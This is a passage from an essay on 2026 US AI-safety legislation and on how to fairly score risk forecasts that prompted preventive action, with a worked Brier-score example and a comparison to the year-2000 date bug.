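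The calls explain much less about the bills themselves, three of which came before Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gives their dates. Members of the House introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend dangerous AI development, in July, and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Sanders and Casar announced their ban on superintelligence on 3 September. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act announced it on 9 September, in the middle of the alarm, but their example of the danger was the Hugging Face attack, which was a past event rather than a forecast. Earlier forecasts may still have helped politicians see why the attack mattered.

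Public opinion gave politicians another reason to act. According to Wiblin's figures, 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% think too slowly. Some voters may hold that view because of expert warnings, and others because they worry about jobs or a nearby data centre.

The White House did less than Congress discussed. Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response from Washington in mid-September, and Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". Amodei's essay is more likely to have influenced the voluntary accord Trump signed with six companies two weeks later, because the accord came soon after the essay and recommended similar steps.

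The companies may have had reasons other than safety for their delays. Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. A postponed training run fits either explanation equally well. Anthropic's transfer of engineers to safety work fits the safety explanation better, since it saves no money.

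Forecasts about rivals may be self-fulfilling. Merton describes two countries that both believe war is inevitable, arm in response to each other, and so help bring the war about. Asked in September about human extinction, Trump said he had no such concern but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". If American leaders refuse limits because they expect China to ignore them, China has less reason to accept limits itself. The forecast then appears to come true, though neither government has found out whether the other would have agreed.

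### Scoring a forecast that prompted prevention

A forecast of a spreading disease can prompt drastic public health measures, and it may then seem wrong in hindsight largely because people acted on it, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out. Counting such a forecast as an ordinary miss would penalize useful warnings, but counting it as a success would let any forecaster who was wrong claim that their warning prevented the outcome.

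The fairest method is to score only the conditional forecast that matches what governments did. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 50% risk of an accident if the government does nothing, a 10% risk if it acts, and an 80% chance that it will act. If the government acts and no accident follows, the 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the 80% forecast gets 0.04. The 50% forecast isn't scored because the government acted. The overall risk implied by these forecasts is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If the forecaster also published that figure, it could be scored whether or not the government acted.

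This leaves the most important figure untested. A rival who put the risk at only 10% even without action would have earned the same score for the accident forecast. Evidence from cases where less was done can sometimes show which estimate was closer. Before the year 2000, organisations spent heavily to fix software that might misread the new date, and few serious failures followed. Countries that prepared much less also had few failures, which suggests some of the warnings were exaggerated, though those countries also benefited from software others had repaired. For AI, researchers could look at incidents at companies that hadn't adopted a safeguard, or test older models without it.

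A forecaster who claims that a warning prevented the outcome also needs to identify an action that was early and large enough to explain the gap between the forecast and what happened. Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons meets this standard fairly well because efforts to control them followed. The AI pauses of 2026 could explain only a small error. If companies haven't automated AI research by 2032, a forecaster who expected it by 2028 can't blame a few pauses that each lasted weeks.

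Forecasters can avoid much of this argument by stating in advance which policies would void a forecast. A forecast that begins "By 2030, unless governments agree to limit training runs" is a good start, but it leaves unclear whether a treaty without inspections would count. A better version would give the limit in FLOP, the countries that must enforce it and the date by which it must take effect, so that someone else could later judge whether the condition had been met without asking the forecaster.
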